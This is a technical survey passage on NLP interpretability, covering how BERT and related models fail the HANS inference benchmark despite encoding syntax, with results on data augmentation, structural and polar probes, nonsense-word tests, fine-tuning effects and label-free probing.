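To test whether the training data were the problem, McCoy and colleagues retrained all four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates, about 8% of MultiNLI's original size. None of the added pairs appeared in the test. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. DAM reached only 26% on non-entailed overlap pairs because it does not represent word order, which more data cannot change. Its MultiNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

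A perfect score after training on the same templates shows that BERT can learn to label these constructions, but it could have memorized the right label for each template without learning anything general. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the retraining five times, each time withholding six of the 30 templates and testing on those.

Overall accuracy on withheld pairs can mislead, because a model that switches from always accepting to always rejecting will appear to have mastered every non-entailed pair. The fair comparison sets entailed and non-entailed pairs of the same construction side by side. Six constructions allow this for BERT, because one retraining run withheld both kinds:

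| Withheld construction | Non-entailed pairs, before and after | Entailed pairs, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap pairs) | 25%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Relative clause (overlap pairs) | 18%, 84% | 99%, 100% |
| Opening adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8%, 84% | 100%, 96% |
| Clause after a verb, such as "said" or "remembered" | 22%, 98% | 99%, 43% |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" or "because" | 50%, 100% | 100%, 3% |
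| Main clause next to such a clause | 0%, 17% | 100%, 97% |

The top three rows show real transfer. The adverbs are the most impressive case, since BERT had to distinguish "probably" from "certainly" without having seen either in the added pairs. It had evidently learned to use the meaning of such words, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. In the fifth row, BERT now rejected nearly every clause of this type, including entailed ones such as "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", so the result in the left column only looks like success.

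BERT failed to generalize from one kind of passive to the other. It scored 0% on non-entailed passives when the added data included only the entailed ones, and 0% on entailed passives, which it had previously got right every time, when the data included only the non-entailed ones. It appears to have learned to give any pair with a passive premise the label that such pairs had in the added data, a new heuristic created by the data meant to remove the old ones.

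Some of the benefit extended beyond HANS. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparisons from an earlier study, which state that one elaborately described animal is or is not nastier than another. Training with all the HANS templates raised accuracy on the short non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73%, but on the long ones only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

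Training on thirty thousand examples might be enough to teach a model syntax it lacked. Min and colleagues reasoned that if BERT already represented the relevant structure but failed to use it, a few examples of one construction should be enough to get BERT to use it, and should help with other constructions too. If the representations were inadequate, BERT would need many examples of each construction.

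They took sentences from MultiNLI and swapped the subject and object. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", for instance, became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version. The first column of figures averages 100 runs without added pairs:

| HANS pairs | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
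|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swaps | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases, non-entailed overlap | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses, non-entailed overlap | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Passives, non-entailed | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Passives, entailed | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| All non-entailed subsequence pairs | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| All non-entailed constituent pairs | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

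Adding about 400 pairs, roughly a thousandth of the training set, eliminated the errors on subject-object swaps and greatly improved accuracy on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help, so the gain depended on grammatical sentences whose roles had changed. This is strong evidence that BERT's pretrained representations made subjects and objects easy to extract, which had been part of the 2019 inference but had not been measured.

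The evidence does not cover every construction. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent passives poorly. The two passive rows also fit a simpler explanation, that the added pairs taught the model to reject any hypothesis whose subject differs from the premise's. A model following this rule would get swaps right, but it would still accept the non-entailed passives and would reject the entailed ones. The rule cannot fully explain the results, because the subjects also differ in the doctor and actor type of pair, where accuracy rose only from 12% to 23%.

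### One hundred runs of the same training

The original 0% on swaps came from a single fine-tuned BERT. Across the 100 runs that McCoy and colleagues described in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, the average was 19%. The runs differed widely on four of the five kinds of non-entailed overlap pair:

| Construction | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 19% | 66% |
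| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On MultiNLI, by contrast, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The 2019 model happened to score unusually low on swaps but was typical on passives. BERT also failed consistently on the other two heuristics, with the best of the 100 runs reaching only 14% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and 24% on constituent pairs. Claims about how BERT handles those pairs therefore hold across the runs, but a claim about swaps should give the range of results.

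Part of the spread comes from how HANS is built. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet, ten times each. After adjusting for test set size, they found that HANS scores varied roughly 7 to 18 times as much as MultiNLI scores, depending on the model. They traced this mainly to correlated predictions. Sentence pairs from the same template are so alike that a model tends to change its answer on many of them at once.

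If a model's answers to 1,000 swap pairs were independent, each with a 19% chance of being right, the standard deviation across runs would be about 1.2 percentage points, but it was 17. So 1,000 pairs from a template provide much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated sentences would. However, the answers would also be correlated if the model in each run learned a rule and applied it throughout.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found signs of such rules in the weights of the same 100 models. They blended the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured the blend's error on MultiNLI. The error stayed low when both models did well on the overlap pairs or both did badly. It rose when one did well and the other badly, as if the two models lay in separate regions of low error with higher error between them. Across all 100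 models, the region a model was in helped predict its accuracy on the overlap pairs.

The models in the larger valley resisted the overlap heuristic but tended to do worse on the constituent pairs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that both groups relied on heuristics. The models in the larger valley were sensitive to phrases and clauses but too often predicted that a premise entails them, while the other group treated sentences as unordered sets of words. On a separate paraphrase-recognition task, longer training did not move models out of the middle of a valley.

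McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the runs would have varied even more if each had started from a separately pretrained encoder. Yang and Park (2026) tested a similar idea in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, using small models trained on geometric facts about cities. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same error. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

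## The structural probe and the syntactic subspace of BERT

BERT's scores on subject-verb agreement concern only the link between a verb and its subject. Hewitt and Manning tested the stronger hypothesis that the same linear map turns BERT's word vectors for any sentence into points whose distances match those between the words in the sentence's whole dependency tree.

### From distances to a tree

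The method starts from the number of links between every pair of words. For "The doctor near the actor danced", under the Stanford scheme, these distances are:

| | The | doctor | near | the | actor | danced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **doctor** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **near** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **actor** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
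| **danced** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Five pairs are at distance 1, and joining them gives the tree.

The distances between BERT's raw vectors need not match this table, because the vectors also carry information about meaning, position and much else. The structural probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix B before measuring:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words in the same sentence, and the double bars stand for length. The entries of B are all that the probe learns. Hewitt and Manning trained it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with parse trees. BERT stayed frozen, and training adjusted B to minimize

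Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_i,j | d_T(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

The inner sum adds up the gaps between the true tree distance d_T and the predicted distance for all pairs of words in a sentence s. For example, if the predicted distance between "actor" and "danced" were 2.2 and the true distance 3, the gap would be 0.8. A sentence of |s| words has |s|² pairs, so dividing by that number keeps long sentences from dominating the total.

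On a new sentence, the probe predicts the distances between words from their vectors alone. It then finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. For six words, the tree always has five links. Joining the words at distance 1 would not work, because the predicted distances are not whole numbers. One way to find the tree is to join the closest pair, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that already has a path between them.

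The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true links that this tree contains. If "danced" came out closest to "actor" and everything else was right, the probe would recover four of the five links, for a UUAS of 80%. Only the order of the distances affects the tree, so taking square roots would not change the score.

These links have no direction. To determine the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix B so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖Bh_i‖², approximates the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. In the example, "danced" has depth 0, "doctor" 1, "The" and "near" 2, "actor" 3, and the second "the" 4. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

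### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances fit the trees much better than ordinary ones, but left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, gave a geometric explanation. Put the root at the origin. Then place every other word by starting from its head and taking a step of length 1 in a new direction, at right angles to all the other steps. The example has five links, so it needs five directions:

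| Word | doctor–danced | The–doctor | near–doctor | actor–near | the–actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| danced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| doctor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| actor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the row for "danced" from the row for "actor" leaves (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the correct tree distance. For "The" and "actor", the difference is (0, 1, −1, −1, 0), which also gives 3. The step from "danced" to "doctor" cancels out because both words share it. This works for any pair of words in any tree because subtraction leaves only the links on the path between them, and by Pythagoras's theorem m perpendicular steps of length 1 give a squared distance of m.

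The squared length of each row also equals the word's depth. But if we shifted all six points by the same vector, the distances would stay the same and the lengths would change. So a map can reproduce every distance correctly and still get the depths wrong.

Ordinary distances cannot fit this sentence's tree. "The", "near" and "danced" are each one link from "doctor" and two links from one another. "Doctor" would therefore have to lie halfway between "The" and "danced", and halfway between "near" and "danced". That would put "The" and "near" at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. The same problem arises wherever a tree branches.

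Fitting the parse tree of an n-word sentence exactly requires n − 1 perpendicular directions. Coenen and colleagues show that random directions give an approximate fit, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. A network could therefore build an approximate tree from local information by placing each word a random step away from its head.

If BERT's vectors matched this ideal exactly, every link in the tree would have a squared length of 1 after the structural probe's map. Coenen and colleagues instead found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation. They take these systematic differences as a sign that BERT's representation contains more than the plain tree.

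### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning compared two versions of BERT with ELMo, an earlier model that also computes contextual vectors, and with several baselines:

| Source of the distances and depths | True links recovered (UUAS) | Roots identified |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| Weighted average of nearby word vectors | 51.7% | 54.3% |
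| Untrained recurrent network (random BiLSTM) | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 90.1% |

The chain joins each word to the next. It does fairly well because about half of all links in English join neighbors. In the example, it gets three of the five links right but misses "doctor"–"danced" and "near"–"actor", which a reader needs to work out who danced.

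The random BiLSTM is a more demanding baseline. It passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network that reads the sentence in both directions but has random weights, so each word's vector contains randomly mixed information about its neighbors. The probe gets the same training as it does on the real models. Hewitt and Manning found that the resulting trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. This network has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer, so the 17-point gap between them comes from ELMo's training rather than the probe's. BERT beats this baseline by 23 points, but the comparison is less exact because BERT has a different design.

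Both versions of BERT did best in their middle layers (BERT-large has 24 in all).

### The size of the syntactic subspace

Hewitt and Manning obtained these results with B's output having as many dimensions as the vectors. They then retrained B with its output limited to k dimensions, for different values of k. Accuracy stopped rising at about 64 to 128 dimensions for ELMo and both versions of BERT. Sixty-four is a twelfth of BERT-base's 768 dimensions and a sixteenth of BERT-large's 1,024. The syntactic subspace is the small part of the space that B keeps.

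Other syntactic properties need even fewer dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, reduced BERT-base's vectors to d dimensions, trained a small neural network on them, and looked for the smallest d that came within five percentage points of the best accuracy. The network needed five or six dimensions, depending on the layer, to name the relation between two linked words, and 13 to 20 to find a word's head. These figures are lower than Hewitt and Manning's partly because a neural network can extract more from a few dimensions than a linear map can, and partly because Hernandez and Andreas's network did not have to predict the distance between every pair of words.

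The subspace is spread across many of the vector's coordinates. When Hernandez and Andreas kept some of BERT's original coordinates and set the rest to zero, they needed to keep more than half to predict parts of speech or relations well.

Coenen and colleagues trained a similar map for word senses, such as the different meanings of "die", and found signs that its subspace is nearly perpendicular to the syntactic one. This would explain how one vector can hold both kinds of information without much interference. Still, recovering syntax from 64 dimensions does not prove that the remaining dimensions contain none, since one good copy of the syntactic information is enough for B to work.

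### Subjects, objects and the polar probe

In "The doctor saw the lawyer", both nouns depend directly on the verb, so each has depth 1 and is one link from "saw". The same is true in "The lawyer saw the doctor". Even a perfect score on distance and depth would therefore not show that BERT's vectors distinguish these two sentences, which a model must do to handle the subject-object swaps in HANS. The vectors may well differ, but the probe's training does not require it.

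Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, calculate how much simpler the probe's task is than full parsing. A five-word sentence, such as the paper's title, has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label. If each link has a direction and one of 36 labels, there are just over a billion.

The missing information might be in the direction from one vector to the other. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, credits a 2020 paper by Ethan Chi and colleagues with the idea that if an adjective modifies a noun, the difference between their transformed vectors may encode that relation. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea with a polar probe, which uses distance to predict whether two words are linked and angle to predict the type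 of link.

Like the structural probe, it is a single matrix B. Its training adds a second term to the distance objective. For two links with difference vectors s and s′, each the head's vector minus the dependent's, this term is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Training thus pulls all subject links toward one direction and all object links toward another, at right angles to the first.

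After training, the prototype for each relation is the average of all its transformed links. To label a new link, the probe computes its cosine with each prototype and picks the relation whose cosine has the largest absolute value. In the example, "saw" minus "doctor" should point along the subject prototype and "saw" minus "lawyer" along the object prototype. The sign of the cosine shows which word is the head. If it is negative, the head is the word that was subtracted.

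The polar probe cannot represent both distance and angle exactly in every sentence. In "the tall angry doctor", both adjectives modify the same noun. If both links had length 1 and pointed the same way, "tall" and "angry" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree. Even so, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe's UUAS was no lower than the structural probe's.

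They trained it on English web text annotated with Universal Dependencies, using BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. To test how well the angles separate relations, they measured how reliably two links of the same type pointed in more similar directions than two links of different types. The polar probe scored 95%, the raw vectors 80% and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. On a model with random weights, the polar probe scored 50%, so the probe could not create the pattern by itself.

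The 80% for raw vectors probably reflects parts of speech, as Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest. Nouns tend to lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so a link from an article to a noun looks different from one between a noun and a verb. Parts of speech do not distinguish subjects from objects, since both usually link a noun to a verb. The polar probe's directions for subjects and objects still differed clearly, but part of that difference could come from position, because English subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it.

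The strictest score counts a link only if its endpoints, direction and label are all correct. BERT-large reached 70.2%, Llama 2 62.9% and Mistral 60.6%. Llama 2's best results came from a 128-dimensional subspace of its 4,096-dimensional representations, so adding labels and directions did not require a much larger subspace than the plain tree.

### An equally simple parser

Programs that parse sentences usually learn from whole trees, not from distances between all pairs of words. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked whether the structural probe gains anything from its unusual objective. They kept the matrix B and the way of measuring distance, but trained B with the loss of an established type of parser, the structured perceptron:

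loss = total predicted distance along the true tree − total predicted distance along the minimum spanning tree

Suppose that four of the five true links in the doctor and actor sentence have a predicted length of 1, that "doctor" and "danced" are 1.4 apart, and that "actor" and "danced" are 1.1 apart. The true tree has a total length of 5.4. The minimum spanning tree attaches "danced" to "actor" instead and has a total length of 5.1, so the loss is 0.3. The loss would fall to zero once "danced" was closer to "doctor" than to "actor". The structural probe's objective would still penalize the two distances for differing from their targets of 1 and 3.

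Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the structural probe with a parser on the last layer of a multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered more links in seven of them, and its unlabeled undirected attachment score (UUAS) in English was 11.1 percentage points higher. On the other main measure from the 2019 work, the correlation between predicted and true distances, the structural probe did better in all nine. That advantage disappeared when they computed the distances from each method's predicted tree instead of its raw output.

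Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that probes do not need special objectives, and they tentatively favored UUAS as the better measure because researchers understand it better. Hewitt and Manning had already conceded that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, but said they aimed to test the strict hypothesis that every pair of words reflects its distance in the tree. A reviewer of the 2020 paper raised the related objection that a method trained with a tree constraint cannot show whether it found trees on its own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe learns from the same trees, expressed as distances.

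The parser gives the better estimate of how many links a linear map can recover from BERT, and the structural probe's scores are probably too low. But the parser's loss does not test whether the distances reflect the tree's overall shape, because it only requires separating near words from far ones. Neither result weakens the evidence that BERT encodes the links.

The restriction to linear maps also lowers the scores. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) replaced the probe's distance with a non-linear one based on a radial basis function, with the same number of learned weights. UUAS rose in all six languages they tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. They suggest the new distance works because its formula resembles the one in BERT that determines how much each word's vector draws on the others. But the new distance has an upper limit, so it cannot represent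 long paths in the tree accurately.

### Nonsense words

A probe that scores higher than the structural probe may still not be detecting syntax, because in ordinary text the meanings of words often indicate the sentence's structure. For example, a probe could predict the links between "doctor", "patient" and "treated" from what usually happens between doctors and patients.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tried to remove such clues. In the test sentences of an English treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", but kept words such as "the" and "near". "The doctor near the actor danced" might become "The skoff near the blurn danced", which has the same syntactic tree. A probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

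They trained two probes on normal sentences from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, then tested them on the nonsense. The parser-style probe lost 15.4 points of UUAS on average. For the structural probe they used the correlation between predicted and true distances. Their comparison was a baseline that ignores the words and always predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length:

| Model | Structural probe's lead on normal sentences | Lead on nonsense sentences |
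|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

BERT's lead fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a plain left-to-right chain.

Some of the success of syntactic probes on normal text therefore comes from meaning. But meaning cannot account for all of it, because BERT still scored 20.4 UUAS points above a baseline without context when Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the parser-style probe. They also warn against attributing the drop to the model. The probes were not trained on nonsense text, and a fairer test would train them on it, but there were too few invented words to do so. The models were not trained on these words either. BERT has to assemble "skoff" from fragments, and the resulting vectors may be unusual in ways unrelated to syntax.

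Real words in unlikely combinations avoid that last problem. In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced the content words in treebanks of five languages with others that occur in the same grammatical context. In a small evaluation, English speakers judged 78% of the new sentences grammatical, against 36% for an older method. A probe for labeled trees kept most of its accuracy on the new sentences, though it did better on the originals. It lost more accuracy in finding links between words than in labeling them, and more on left-to-right models than on masked ones like BERT.

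In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) used natural text to test whether the structural and polar probes fail more often on words that the language model finds hard to predict, as they should if they depend heavily on familiar combinations of words. Predictability made almost no difference. The probes' accuracy depended instead on how far apart the two linked words were and how deep in the tree their link was.

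### Nearby nouns and distant clauses

The effect of distance is a particular problem for the doctor and actor sentence. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2025) also generated sentences with the same structure, such as "The mouse by the cat moves". The probes often linked the verb to both nouns and missed the link between the preposition and its noun, and they produced more wrong trees than correct ones. They did worse when the nouns were both singular or both plural, so that the verb's form fitted either. The error was less common with masked models such as BERT than with left-to-right models.

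This seems to contradict an earlier demonstration in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, which shows probe distances for BERT-large on four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between the subject and the verb. The subject and verb stay close in all four, although the trees contain mistakes elsewhere, such as an article attached to a verb. But the four sentences are only an illustration, whereas the 2025 test used tens of thousands.

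When the probe produces a wrong tree, the model may still represent the structure correctly. Most links in the training text join adjacent words, so the probe may learn to favor neighbors. The model may also encode long links in a nonlinear way that B distorts, or it may fail to encode them. Diego-Simón and colleagues list all three as possible causes, but their experiments do not distinguish between them.

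UUAS averages over all links, so it doesn't show how scores differ between relations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate score for each relation in the Penn Treebank. In BERT-base, links between a verb and its object were easier to recover than those between a verb and its subject. Fixed expressions and the auxiliary verbs of passives scored highest, and links between two clauses scored lowest.

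The usual distance between a relation's words and the variety of its heads explained most of the variation between relations. Together with the spread of the distances, they accounted for 74% of the variance. Even at the same distance, probes did worse on relations whose heads were many dissimilar words. Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on how abstractly the models represent syntax, since an abstract notion of "subject" would apply equally to all verbs. The pattern held in all five models they tested, including one with 6 billion parameters that scored 3 points below BERT-base.

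Rare relations barely affect the overall score. The lowest-scoring relation links the two verbs in the HANS premise "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist". It accounts for only 372 of the 47,332 links in the test set, so a probe could miss all of them and lose less than one point of UUAS.

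## What fine-tuned inference models still encode when they answer wrongly

Most of the evidence from structural probes concerns BERT before fine-tuning, but the models that failed on HANS had been fine-tuned on MultiNLI. To show that a model encodes the relevant structure and still answers by heuristic, researchers have to measure both in the same fine-tuned model.

### Syntax during fine-tuning

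Merchant and colleagues found that training on MultiNLI lowered BERT's score on dependency relations by only half a point. They also ran seven other probing tasks on the same model. The largest drop was in labeling phrases, from 84.4 to 82.2, while BERT with random weights scored 71.5 on that task. On most of the tasks, the drop was no larger than the usual difference between two fine-tuning runs.

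They also trained structural probes on the fine-tuned model, and the scores dropped slightly, mainly in the last layer. The share of correct links and roots fell more than the correlation between predicted and true distances, so the overall shape of the trees changed little. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) also describes the changes to the higher layers as slight.

However, these probes use single sentences from other sources. Merchant and colleagues compared vectors before and after fine-tuning and found much larger changes on MultiNLI's own sentence pairs than on Wikipedia sentences. HANS pairs have the same format as MultiNLI pairs, so their vectors may retain less syntactic information after fine-tuning than the probe scores suggest.

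The fine-tuning task also matters. In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks, with five random seeds per task. They saved the model 30 times during each run and trained structural probes on layer 7 of each saved version.

| Task used for fine-tuning | What happened to the share of links recovered (UUAS) |
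|---|---|
| Dependency parsing, constituency parsing | Rose sharply early on, then held |
| Part-of-speech tagging | Fell markedly throughout |
| Semantic role labeling (who did what to whom) | Fell about 12 points at the start, then declined slowly |
| Question answering | Declined gradually |
| Paraphrase identification | Declined slightly |

Part-of-speech tagging rarely requires a sentence's syntax tree, even though it looks like a syntactic task. Many English words have one usual part of speech, and the neighboring words determine most of the other cases.

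Pérez-Mayos and colleagues describe the last three tasks as mostly preserving syntax, because the correlation between predicted and true distances stayed stable. This understates the loss for semantic role labeling. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, layer 7 of BERT-base beat an untrained recurrent network by 20 points, so a loss of 12 points would remove more than half of that lead.

None of the six tasks was NLI. The closest is paraphrase identification, which also assigns one label to a pair of sentences, and fine-tuning on it did little damage to BERT's encoding of syntax. Together with the MultiNLI results, this makes it unlikely that BERT fails on HANS because fine-tuning erased the syntactic information it had encoded.

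### A second boundary through the same vectors

Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined the classification token's last-layer vector, the only vector the classifier head reads. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on MultiNLI five times each. They froze the models, ran several challenge sets through them, and trained a new linear classifier on each set's vectors and correct labels.

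The new classifier is a logistic regression. For two labels, it computes

p(entailment) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the vector, and training chooses the weights w and the number b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The classifier answers "entailment" when w·h + b is positive, so its boundary is a flat surface through the vector space. Delbari and Pilehvar call its accuracy linear separability. As a control, they shuffled the labels and fitted the boundary again.

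| | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (matched), model's own answers | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.5% |
| HANS, entailed pairs, model's own answers | 97.3% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| HANS, non-entailed pairs, model's own answers | 9.6% | 32.4% | 50.1% |
| HANS, all pairs, new boundary | 91.1% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| HANS, new boundary with shuffled labels | 56.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| Numerical reasoning, model's own answers | 35.1% | 42.6% | 59.5% |
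| Numerical reasoning, new boundary | 96.3% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Numerical reasoning, new boundary with shuffled labels | 51.5% | 51.5% | 50.3% |

The numerical pairs come from a stress test that combines premises from math problems with generated hypotheses. DistilBERT's 35.1% accuracy is close to chance for three labels, yet a linear classifier sorts almost all its vectors correctly.

A probe can score well on an encoder's output even when the full model scores poorly on HANS. Suppose, as a simplified case, that the encoder turned each sentence pair into two numbers, one for word overlap and one for whether the two sentences assign the same roles. Most high-overlap pairs in the training data are entailments, so the classification head could do well by labeling every pair whose first number is above 2 as entailment. In HANS, the entailed pairs might lie near (5, 1) and the others near (5,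 −1). The head would label them all as entailment and score 50%, although the sign of the second number would separate them perfectly.

### The misaligned-head explanation

Delbari and Pilehvar plotted a fine-tuned model's vectors for 30,000 MultiNLI pairs and 30,000 HANS pairs along the three directions in which the vectors varied most. The MultiNLI pairs formed three petals, one for each label. Most HANS pairs lay in the entailment petal, but the entailed and non-entailed pairs occupied different parts of it.

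Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder represents the information needed to classify HANS examples correctly, but that the classifier head draws its boundaries in the wrong place for them. Fine-tuning fits those boundaries only to MultiNLI, so training never penalizes errors on other kinds of sentence pairs.

They use the same idea to explain why HANS scores vary so much between runs. Two BERT runs scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS but had almost the same linear separability, 95.5% and 95.0%. On their account, the encoder learns the same thing every time and the randomly initialized head varies.

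The comparison supports only part of this. It covers two runs, and Delbari and Pilehvar fitted a separate boundary for each, so the two encoders could have arranged the pairs differently and still received the same score. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder in every run. To isolate the last layer's effect, researchers would have to freeze the encoder and retrain only that layer.

A misaligned head also does not rule out a heuristic, because "misalignment" describes where in the network the mistake appears, not why training produced it. The encoder places non-entailed HANS pairs among the entailments, as it would if the network had learned to treat high word overlap as entailment.

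Delbari and Pilehvar tried to rule out word overlap as the cause by balancing the training data. They sorted the MultiNLI pairs into 100 bins by percentage of overlap and discarded pairs until each bin had equal numbers of the three labels. This left 235,000 of the 392,000 pairs.

| BERT trained on | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.7% | 97.7% | 32.4% | 65.0% |
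| Balanced pairs | 81.6% | 79.1% | 48.8% | 63.9% |

They argue that balancing should have improved the overall HANS score if overlap were the main cause of the bias. But balancing did reduce the bias, lowering the share of non-entailed pairs that BERT accepted from 67.6% to 51.2%. BERT also accepted fewer of the entailed pairs, so it became more cautious about high overlap without getting better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

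We would expect this result from removing a cue without supplying a better one. Balancing adds no pairs in which a change of structure changes the label, whereas Min and colleagues added a few hundred such pairs by swapping subjects and objects. The experiment therefore shows that correcting the label counts is not enough, but overlap may still have mattered.

### A probe that learns without labels

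A supervised probe's score may partly reflect what the probe learned from the labels. *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux, 2025) therefore paired logistic regression with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which probes the vectors without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) had introduced CCS to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, regardless of what it outputs.

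CCS starts by writing each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". For NLI, the question is whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The model turns both versions into vectors. The "yes" vectors all share whatever comes from ending in "yes", so CCS subtracts the average "yes" vector from each of them, and does the same for "no". It then looks for a linear map, followed by the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression, that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the smallest possible loss:

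loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss does not determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues therefore score both possibilities and keep the higher accuracy, so accuracy on a test set cannot fall below 50%.

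On ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

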